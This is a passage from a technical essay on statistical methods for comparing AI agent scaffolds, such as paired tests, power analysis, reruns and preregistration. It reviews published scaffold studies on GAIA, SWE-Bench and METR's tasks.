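Someone who pays for the runs may care more about money than about tokens. Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If the baseline solves 44% of tasks at $2 a run, each success costs about $4.55. If the new scaffold solves 52% at $3 a run, each success costs about $5.77. The new scaffold is worse value even though it solves more tasks, at least for someone who can leave some of them unsolved.

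### Several attempts and one answer

Instead of working longer, an agent can try again from the start. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. But a system that makes eight attempts reaches that success rate only if it can recognise a correct answer whenever there is one. If it picks at random, it is right 20% of the time. If it picks a correct answer in 60% of the cases where there is one, its success rate is about 50%.

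The calculation also assumes that every task has the same 20% chance of being solved. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others averages 20%, but its pass@8 is also only 20%.

In some settings, it is immediately clear which attempts succeeded. An attacker who tries eight ways into a computer finds out which of them worked, so pass@8 is a sensible measure of the threat. But a company whose agent drafts eight replies to a customer has to choose one to send, so pass@8 would badly overstate how well the agent will do.

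McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognizing a correct answer matters by letting models submit many answers in one run. Depending on the condition, the model learned either whether each answer was correct or only that the scaffold had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the additional submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

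Even the 9.3 points are more than a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct, including answers the model later replaced with wrong ones. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, models gained only about 4 of the 14 points available.

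A scaffold that makes eight attempts costs about eight times as much to run as one that makes a single attempt. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same total budget, either for one long run or for eight attempts with the same method of choosing among them. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment. This is probably because each new attempt in such an environment has to repeat the early steps before getting further.

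### Running both scaffolds on every task

Running the new scaffold only on the tasks that the baseline failed saves money, but it can make a useless scaffold look helpful. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50 in one run, and if the evaluator reruns those 50 with nothing changed, about 25 pass. An evaluator who had added a useless component before the rerun could report that it solved half of the failed tasks, or that it raised the score from 50% to 75%.

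The error is smaller on real benchmarks, though still serious, because they contain many tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, the success rate is 95% on 80 tasks, 5% on another 80 and 50% on the remaining 40. The agent fails about 100 tasks in the first round and passes about 18 of those on an unchanged rerun, which raises the score from 50% to nearly 59%.

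An evaluator may still choose to test on tasks that the baseline has failed, or on borderline tasks, where gains look larger than they would on a whole benchmark. Both the baseline and the scaffold then need new runs on the chosen tasks. In the example above, the baseline and the scaffold with the useless component would each solve about 18 of the 100 tasks in the new runs, so the false gain would disappear.

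Both arms should also run on the same days, ideally alternating. The International Network notes that companies serving a model can change its configuration in ways that affect its abilities, and that what is nominally the same model may perform differently depending on which company serves it. If the baseline runs took place in March and the scaffolded runs in May, such a change could look like an effect of the scaffold.

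The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count crashed runs. METR's rule of fixing bugs and rerunning the affected tasks makes sense for estimating what a model could do, but in a comparison, the new scaffold has more code and therefore more ways to crash. Suppose 10 of its 100 runs crash and it solves 47 of the other 90. Its score is 52% if the evaluator excludes the crashed runs and 47% if they count as failures, so its gain over a baseline of 44% is either 8 points or 3.

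If a server outage ended the run, the evaluator should rerun it. If the scaffold's own code failed, how to count the run depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Someone deciding whether to deploy this scaffold should count the crash as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether searchable logs are a good idea can fix the bug and rerun, as long as the fix changes nothing else. Reruns can bias the comparison, though, because crashes are not always random. A scaffold that runs out of memory after 400 messages will crash mostly in runs that are already going badly, and rerunning those gives them a second chance that other failed runs don't get.

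METR warns researchers not to use their discretion over reruns to lower a score, since a developer may want its model to look less dangerous. People who have just built a scaffold are tempted to raise it instead. It helps if whoever classifies the crashes doesn't know whether each run used the scaffold.

### A paired test for the pipeline scaffold

Suppose the evaluator now runs both scaffolds once on each of 100 new debugging tasks:

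| | Baseline solves | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold solves | 38 | 14 |
| New scaffold fails | 6 | 42 |

The agent solves 52 tasks with the new scaffold and 44 with the baseline, a gain of 8 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 30-point gain on the original pipeline, but the evaluator built the scaffold around that pipeline, and in many of the new tasks the agent may never lose anything important.

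To see how far the gain could be due to chance, the evaluator needs its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with other tasks of the same kind. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new scaffold solves, $c$ the number that only the baseline solves, and $n$ the total. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{20-\frac{64}{100}} = 0.044$$

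or 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about –1 to 17 points.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as results from separate sets of tasks would calculate

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{100} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{100}} = 0.070$$

and get an interval from about –6 to 22 points. The paired calculation is more precise because the two scaffolds had the same result on 80 of the 100 tasks. A very hard task lowers both scores equally, so it has no effect on the difference.

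A sign test on the 20 tasks with different results gives another simple check. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would happen about 12% of the time. The evidence weakly favours the new scaffold. A gain of 15 points would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that the scaffold is useless.

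The table also shows a second problem with retesting only failures. An evaluator who ran the new scaffold on just the 56 tasks that the baseline failed would have found the 14 gains and none of the 6 losses. The score would have seemed to rise from 44% to 58%. The 6 losses may be due to chance, but their transcripts are worth reading in case the extra tools caused them.

### How many tasks are enough

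Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of tasks should be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the scaffolds differ and $\delta$ is the true gain. With $d = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.08$, this comes to about 237 tasks. If each arm used different tasks, the evaluator would need about 608 for each. A true gain of 4 points, with the same $d$, would take about 970 tasks even with pairing.

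The International Network's proportions are poorly suited to a scaffold comparison because, with 20–30% of the collection used as the test set, a test on 237 tasks needs a collection of roughly 800 to 1,200. With 25 test tasks, the margin of error in the pipeline example would be 17 points either way.

The Network recommends using this kind of power analysis to choose the number of items. The evaluator should run it before the test, taking $d$ and $\delta$ from the development set or from the smallest gain worth having. If the evaluator instead keeps adding tasks until the interval excludes zero, even a useless scaffold will eventually appear to produce a gain.

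### Repeated runs of the same task

When new tasks are hard to find, repeating the existing ones also helps, but less than the same number of runs on new tasks would. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 100 tasks five times in each arm, which gives 500 runs per arm but still only 100 tasks. If one task happens to suit the log search unusually well, all five of its runs with the log search will tend to benefit.

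The evaluator should first calculate, for each task, the success rate with the new scaffold minus the success rate with the baseline. The gain is the average of these 100 differences. One way to get its confidence interval is to resample the tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task together, from both arms.
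3. Calculate the average gain for this new collection.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

AISI uses a variant of this method, resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times, to show the uncertainty in its estimates of the longest cyber task each model can reliably finish.

A formula shows what the extra runs are worth. If the true gain varies between tasks with variance $v_t$, and chance adds variance $v_r$ to the difference between one pair of runs, then with $r$ runs per arm on each of $n$ tasks

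$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v_t + v_r/r}{n}}$$

In the pipeline example the two variances add up to 0.1936. Suppose 0.04 of this comes from differences between tasks and the rest from chance:

| Design | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run in each arm | 4.4 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs in each arm | 2.7 points |
| 500 tasks, one run in each arm | 2.0 points |

Treating the 500 runs in the second design as 500 separate tasks would understate the standard error, giving 2.0 points instead of 2.7. Running each task five times is still a clear improvement. If the gain were again 8 points, the interval would run from about 3 to 13 and exclude zero.

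All of this assumes the evaluator wants to know about debugging tasks in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar tasks the benchmark could have included, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks, the differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty, and the standard error with five runs falls to about 1.8 points. A company whose agent does the same 100 jobs every night could use that figure. Claims that a scaffold helps a model nearly always concern other tasks too, so they need the larger standard error.

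### An identical rerun on τ-bench

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a small comparison can vary by chance. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with four scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in all four on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

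A model's score can change between runs even when the scaffold stays the same, which makes differences between scaffolds harder to interpret. GPT-4o solved 10 of the 15 tasks in its best scaffold (0.667) and 6 in its worst (0.400). Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice in the scaffold based on tool calls, without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. Two tasks changed from failure to success, and the other 13 had the same result. If the second run had used a new scaffold, an evaluator could have credited that scaffold with a gain of 13 points.

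Sign tests between the best and worst scaffold were not significant for any of the three models. For GPT-4o, six tasks favoured the better scaffold and two the worse one, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 29% of the time. All three models did worst with the same scaffold, a version of ReAct, which is some evidence against it. Pooling the three models gives 15 results for the better scaffold and 5 for the worse, and a sign test on these would give a p-value of about 0.04. However, the models attempted the same 15 tasks, so the 20 results are not independent. The best and worst scaffolds could also only be identified from the scores, and comparing the extremes exaggerates the difference. Zhang and colleagues sensibly present the numbers as estimates and draw no firm conclusion about any single pair.

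### Writing down the plan in advance

An evaluator who has seen the results can usually find a defensible analysis that favours the scaffold. They could leave out the crashed runs, report only the one budget where the scaffold was ahead, or focus on tasks where it did well. Preregistration limits this freedom because the evaluator records the analysis plan before collecting data.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a procedure for AI evaluations modelled partly on practice in medicine and psychology, where the incentive to publish positive results had led researchers to report their findings selectively. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan before they run anything. They may change the plan later, but they must document and justify each change. Under the International Network's stricter definition, reviewers should approve the experiments and a draft of the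 report before the evaluators start setting up the model.

For the pipeline scaffold, the plan might fit on a page:

- **Arms:** the exact code of both scaffolds and the exact version of the model.
- **Tasks:** the list of test tasks and the number of runs of each.
- **Budget:** 5 million tokens per run, including every call that helps the agent.
- **Crashes:** which ones lead to a rerun and which count as failures.
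- **Analysis:** the average gain per task, with an interval from resampling tasks.
- **Decision:** the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost of the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues preregistered another part of their study, but this only partly protected them. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. They predicted that agents would do worse when faults became more frequent during a task than when faults stayed at a constant rate with the same average. Their first experiment used a different scaffold and a different score from the registered plan. Under this setup, a model could affect its result only by choosing to skip a faulty page, and no model did so in any of the 120 runs. The experiment therefore could hardly have detected an effect, and it found none. Zhang and colleagues disclosed the departure from the plan and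 did not count the result as evidence against their prediction.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment as registered. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with the escalating faults, on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant difference that met their criterion for confirming the prediction. But the difference disappeared when they scored the same runs by whether the submitted records were correct. The registered score depended on the submission's format and the agent's own account of its work. When they submitted a set of invented records, it scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. They had committed to this poor measure in their plan, and a check like this before registration could have exposed the problem.

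## How much scaffolds have changed scores

Some researchers have found no detectable difference between a simple scaffold and an elaborate one, while others have reported gaps of nearly 30 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model. The comparisons with the largest gaps also had the most differences between their two arms besides scaffold structure.

### Early estimates

An early estimate of what scaffolds are worth came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much extra training would have improved a model by the same amount. If a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches some score with a scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need $C'$ to match it, the compute-equivalent gain is

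$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues put this gain at more than 10 for agents. The figure comes from one agent, Language Agent Tree Search, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the baseline, which was a prompt with a few solved examples. As METR later pointed out, the agent also relies on feedback on repeated submissions. Many tasks don't provide that feedback.

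Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers, without running experiments of their own, and said they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 10 on one benchmark doesn't make a scaffold as useful as ten times as much training, because extra training helps with most tasks and a scaffold may help with only a few.

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that compared the effects of training and scaffolding on the same 195 tasks. The tasks included small coding problems, server repairs, estimation questions and web research. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had levelled off.

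METR first compared versions of GPT-4 using the same simple scaffold. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 version solved 30% (±6). METR then improved the scaffold for the June 2023 version with better tools, new prompts and a reward model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

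This result is weaker evidence against scaffolding than it may seem. Treating the two scores as independent gives a confidence interval of about zero to 16 points for the scaffold's gain, so the scaffold may have helped a good deal. The 25-point gain from OpenAI's training is also uncertain, because METR spent only a day or two on a prompt for the base model and thinks more work would have raised the model's score.

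METR warned that its choice of tasks may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It picked tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty, and it kept some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them. Gains on such a collection look larger than they would on tasks of all difficulties, as with the borderline tasks discussed earlier. But METR also left many obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than 8 points.

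### Why 33% and 62.2% are not a controlled comparison

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gap between scaffolds while forecasting how well agents would do on several benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold, while the best public leaderboard entry known to use that model solved 62.2%.

The runs behind the two scores differ in much more than the structure of the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window filled. The best leaderboard scaffolds typically let a model use more computation. They also often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as through separate prompts for locating a bug, writing test cases and trying again. Since the benchmark's tasks are public, developers could also tune a scaffold on the same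 tasks used to score it.

The 62.2% was also the highest of many entries, and the highest score in a large group tends to include some luck. The scores may also come from different versions of the model, since Anthropic refers to an "updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Anthropic does say that scaffolding can change a model's SWE-bench score significantly.

Pimpale and colleagues used the two figures as examples of low and high elicitation and did not claim to have isolated the effect of the scaffold. The comparison shows how far a hurried evaluation's score can fall below the best public result, but not how much of the 29-point difference came from any particular component.

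Their forecasts for January 2026 suggest that the gap also depends on how much work people have put into scaffolds for a benchmark. They predicted scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

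METR's published time horizons come mostly from its own two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Readers often suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them. In February 2026, METR tested this on its enlarged collection of tasks:

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Token budget | Share of samples in which the company's scaffold won |
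|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For the last column, METR used bootstrapping, the resampling method described earlier, and compared the two scaffolds' time horizons in each sample. A share of 50.7% gives no reason to prefer either scaffold. With GPT-5, Triframe had the longer time horizon in about 85% of samples, which is only weak evidence that it is better than Codex.

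To treat the companies' scaffolds fairly, METR looked for tasks on which they had done much worse than its own and read those transcripts for technical faults. In some runs, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. These corrections probably helped the companies' scaffolds, since METR looked for faults where those scaffolds had done badly, but the companies' scaffolds still showed no advantage.

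The baselines were also fairly strong, because each company's scaffold was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

The transcripts suggest one reason the companies' scaffolds did not do better. Developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to save the changes. In one task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the results. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might improve these scaffolds moderately.

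METR concludes that Claude Code and Codex make no huge difference for these two models, and expects the same of other recent models. The bootstrap shares alone do not rule out a moderate difference, such as a doubling of a model's time horizon. With the slope used earlier, a doubling would raise the model's success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks at the original horizon, a gain many users would care about.

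### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports much larger effects. GAIA's questions require a general assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds into a short answer. Starace preregistered the study and ran five models in each of three scaffolds on 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

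The baseline was the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect's version of GAIA. In the second scaffold, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model writes a plan in one call, carries it out in another, and decides in a third whether to accept the answer or send it back for more work. The third, a planner-executor, writes its plan once, before it can use any tools.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. The first two columns of results exclude runs cut short by a fault in Anthropic's service.

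| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting the faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Each gap is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, so it cannot be negative, and even three identical scaffolds would show a small gap by chance. Starace treats GPT-5.5 as a borderline case because the confidence interval for its gap excludes zero, but intervals for this kind of measure nearly always exclude zero. When he compared GPT-5.5's scaffolds two at a time, none of the differences was significant.

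The headline figure of 28 points (95% confidence interval 21 to 36) is for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, and it depends on how the faulty runs are treated. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that Anthropic's Python software could not read. The scaffold included the unreadable result in its next request, the service rejected the request, and the run ended. Starace patched the software, but the error still ended some later runs. It affected 314 runs, all with a Claude model in Planner-Actor-Rater or the planner-executor.

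On the harder questions, Opus succeeded in 144 of 258 runs (56%) with ReAct and 180 of 258 (70%) with Planner-Actor-Rater. The fault ended 43 of the other Planner-Actor-Rater runs. Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over ReAct is 14 percentage points if those 43 runs count as failures. If they are excluded, its success rate rises to 84% (180 of 215) and its lead to 28 points.

Starace recommends the second figure as the corrected one. That figure is accurate only if the faulty runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful. In the third round of attempts, the fault occurred after Inspect had shortened the conversation, so it probably affected long runs more, and long runs are often the ones going badly. If half of the 43 runs would have succeeded, the gap would be about 22 points. All of Opus's faulty runs were second or third attempts, so comparing only first attempts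 would avoid the problem.

The scaffolds also had different tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and the planner-executor had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser instead. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and lists the difference as a limitation. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the effect of the tools and the structure together.

Only comparing Planner-Actor-Rater with the planner-executor isolates the effect of structure. For Opus on the harder questions, their scores differ by 1 point with the faulty runs excluded and 4 points with them included, and neither difference is significant. Better tools may explain most of Opus's gap, or both structures may help Opus about equally.

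The scaffold's structure did matter for two other models. Haiku scored 26 points lower with the planner-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. Both differences are significant.

### The prediction about stronger models

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but concludes that the prediction failed and that better models will not necessarily make scaffolds matter less. The prediction was plausible because a capable model might plan and check its work without being told to. On the easier questions, the Claude models fit the prediction once the faulty runs are removed, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions, however, Opus had the largest gap of all.

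He offers two explanations. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard enough to need it. Or the easy questions may have left Opus little room to improve, since it already solved 83% of them with ReAct. He says he cannot tell from the data which is right.

The case against Starace's prediction is weaker because Opus's large gap comes from the comparison with ReAct, the scaffold without the search tool. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, scores on the harder questions differed by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, the order Starace predicted. Gemini's 11-point difference is still evidence against a general rule that the strongest models are the least sensitive to the scaffold.

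Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct only on the harder questions. Without the faulty runs, it did so for all three Claude models, by 19 to 28 points, but not significantly for Gemini or GPT-5.5. He concludes that the advantage depends on the model's family, but the difference may instead come from the search services, because the search tool used each company's own service where there was one. He expected the planner-executor to help most with questions that came with documents. It did not, but there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already solved all the harder ones with ReAct.

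### A small effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues (October 2026) found much smaller differences in software engineering. They ran three open-weight models, at their highest thinking settings, on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Each run had a 50-minute limit. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode don't have that command limit, and they add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

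| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, the 1.7 points (11 tasks) between Pi and OpenCode for Kimi K3. Part of that difference may come from Pi and OpenCode installing a different version of Node, a program that some tasks depend on. This made the grader crash on work that might have been correct, which lost Kimi K3 five runs in Pi and two in OpenCode.

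Inkling's results are harder to dismiss, because it solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode offer similar kinds of tools, so access to those tools cannot alone explain why Inkling did so much worse in Pi.

Dan and colleagues calculate that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in success and failure, compared with 2.7% for the model. Even an important cause explains little of this variance, because single pass-or-fail results vary so much. If one scaffold solved 50% of tasks and another 60%, the choice between them would explain only 1% of the variance. For Opus's scores of 56% and 84% on GAIA, the figure would be about 9%. In Dan and colleagues' study, the three scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% across all the models.

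The models were also close to the maximum score, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. If a scaffold changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, Kimi K3's difference of 1.7 points would correspond to about 14 points on a task that it solves half the time, and Inkling's 7.5 points to about 17. These conversions are rough, especially for Kimi K3, whose difference could be as small as 0.3 points. But the benchmark cannot show that scaffolds would matter as little on harder software tasks.

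For one model, the choice of scaffold affected token use more than score. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens for each task it solved in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. Pi would therefore suit someone who pays by the token and can accept a slightly lower score. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task in every scaffold, so the saving may not carry over to other models. In Starace's results, each correct answer from Opus on the harder GAIA questions cost $0.57 with ReAct and $0.86 with Planner-Actor-Rater, counting the faulty runs as failures.

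### Why the results differ

Differences in how each study measured success explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In Starace's statistical model, the benefit of Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct for Opus is 0.4 logits if the faulty runs count as failures and 1.2 if they are excluded. With the slope used earlier, a benefit of 0.4 logits would lengthen a time horizon by about 60%, which METR could easily have missed, while 1.2 logits would quadruple it, which METR would probably have noticed.

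A weak baseline makes any improvement look larger. METR tested this in 2024 by running GPT-4 in AutoGPT and in a version of ReAct built with LangChain, two popular open-source packages. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent did very badly until METR added handling for long outputs and commands that ran too long. An evaluator who had used either package as the baseline would have reported a larger gain from METR's best scaffold.

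None of the three 2026 studies directly tested the baseline's quality, which may have contributed to the GAIA gaps. Starace used Inspect's ReAct agent unchanged but wrote the prompts for his other two scaffolds himself. Those prompts repeat the answer-format instructions, and the rater checks an answer's format before accepting it. A correct answer can fail if its format is wrong. Reading the failed ReAct runs would show how many failed for this reason.

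How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. Starace partly tested this by using the same models and scaffolds on both levels of GAIA. With the faulty runs excluded, Planner-Actor-Rater had no advantage over ReAct for Opus on the easier questions but a large one on the harder questions. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the difference between Inkling's best and worst scaffold was 7.5 points on all the tasks but about 22 on the 51 hardest. Dan and colleagues chose those 51 partly because models had failed them, which magnifies differences between scaffolds. The two studies used different models and scaffolds, so the contrast between GAIA and SWE-Bench Pro V2 might come from the kind of work or from something else.

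Tool access is a likely cause of the GAIA gaps, but Starace's experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the scaffold's structure. Giving ReAct the same search tool and text editor as the other scaffolds would show how much the tools matter on this benchmark. If Opus then scored about 84% with ReAct, the tools would explain nearly the whole gap. For software tasks, Dan and colleagues varied the tools along with other parts of the scaffold. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with only a command line as with special tools for files. A command line can already search and edit files, whereas an agent without a search tool may struggle to find the right web page.

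METR tested the effect of the token budget more directly. It worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, so it ran Opus 4.5 again with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus used about 314,000 tokens per run on average in both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, so more computation does not explain Planner-Actor-Rater's better score. Planner-Actor-Rater also made fewer tool calls on these questions, with about 9 per run averaged over all five models, compared with 22 for ReAct and 6 for the planner-executor. A shortage of tokens or time could still affect other results, including the 33% that Pimpale and colleagues measured with a limit of 50 messages.

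Starace also turned off the models' private reasoning to save money, although his registered plan had it on. Without it, a scaffold that requires a written plan may supply thinking that the model would otherwise have done unprompted. Dan and colleagues used the highest thinking settings and found little effect in two of their three models. Rerunning the GAIA experiment with reasoning on would test this explanation.

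Finally, a company may train a model inside the scaffold it sells, so that the model learns to use that scaffold's tools and prompts. METR says that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, yet neither scaffold did better than METR's. But METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex could plausibly do much better in Codex, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

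A direct test would run both GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex in both Codex and Triframe. If GPT-5-Codex is simply the better model for these tasks, it should outscore GPT-5 by about the same margin in either scaffold. If training within Codex matters, the margin should be larger in Codex.

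## Comparing models that respond differently to scaffolds

If GPT-5-Codex beat GPT-5 by a wider margin in Codex than in Triframe, the two models would be responding differently to the same change of scaffold. This is an interaction, like the one between the search tool and the notes file in the pipeline scaffold. A large one can reverse the answer to the question of which model is better. Suppose an evaluator runs two models in a plain ReAct loop and in a scaffold that adds a plan and a review:

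| | Plain loop | Plan and review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| Average | 52.5% | 60% | 56.25% |

Model A leads model B by 15 points in the plain loop but trails by 10 with the plan and review. Perhaps A plans without being told to, so the extra steps only use up its budget, while B tends to submit unchecked work. Each lead reflects the scaffold as well as the model. A's average is 2.5 points higher, but that average depends on which two scaffolds the evaluator happened to try.

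The added structure changes B's score by 20 points and A's by –5, so the interaction is 25 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, calculates an interaction for each combination by subtracting the averages for the model and the scaffold and adding back the overall average. For A in the plain loop this gives

$$60 - 57.5 - 52.5 + 56.25 = 6.25$$

so A does about 6 points better there than its own average and the scaffold's average would suggest.

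An interaction that doesn't reverse the order can appear on one scale and not on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where a general-purpose scaffold replaced one made for software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. In logits there is one, because GPT-5 lost about 1.8 and Sonnet about 1.4. A reversal like the one in the invented table appears on either scale.

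### Large scaffold effects on one leaderboard, tiny ones on another

The Sonnet and GPT-5 scores come from a public collection of agent results that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The collection usually includes results for each model in two scaffolds per benchmark, one made for that benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model acts by writing Python code. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analyses the collection's results for 18 models on eight benchmarks.

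The effect of changing scaffold differed a great deal between models. On GAIA, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold helped every model and reduced its cost.

The largest differences were in cost. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues obtained this figure by plotting, for each scaffold, the lowest price at which any model reached a given accuracy, so the two points being compared may belong to different models.

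They also used a regression to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score, in logits, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variance (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold to these predictors improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This calculation favours the scaffolds in two ways. Better models usually cost more, so including cost removes some of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so their effects can be specific to that benchmark, while each model gets a single effect for all eight. A single effect poorly describes a model that is good at programming but bad at browsing the web.

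On SWE-Bench Pro V2, by contrast, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance. The results disagree partly because Dan and colleagues analysed single runs, whereas Gundlach and colleagues analysed whole benchmark scores, which average out much of the variation between runs. In the invented table, the scaffold accounts for 26% of the variance between the four scores but only about 0.6% of the variance between single runs.

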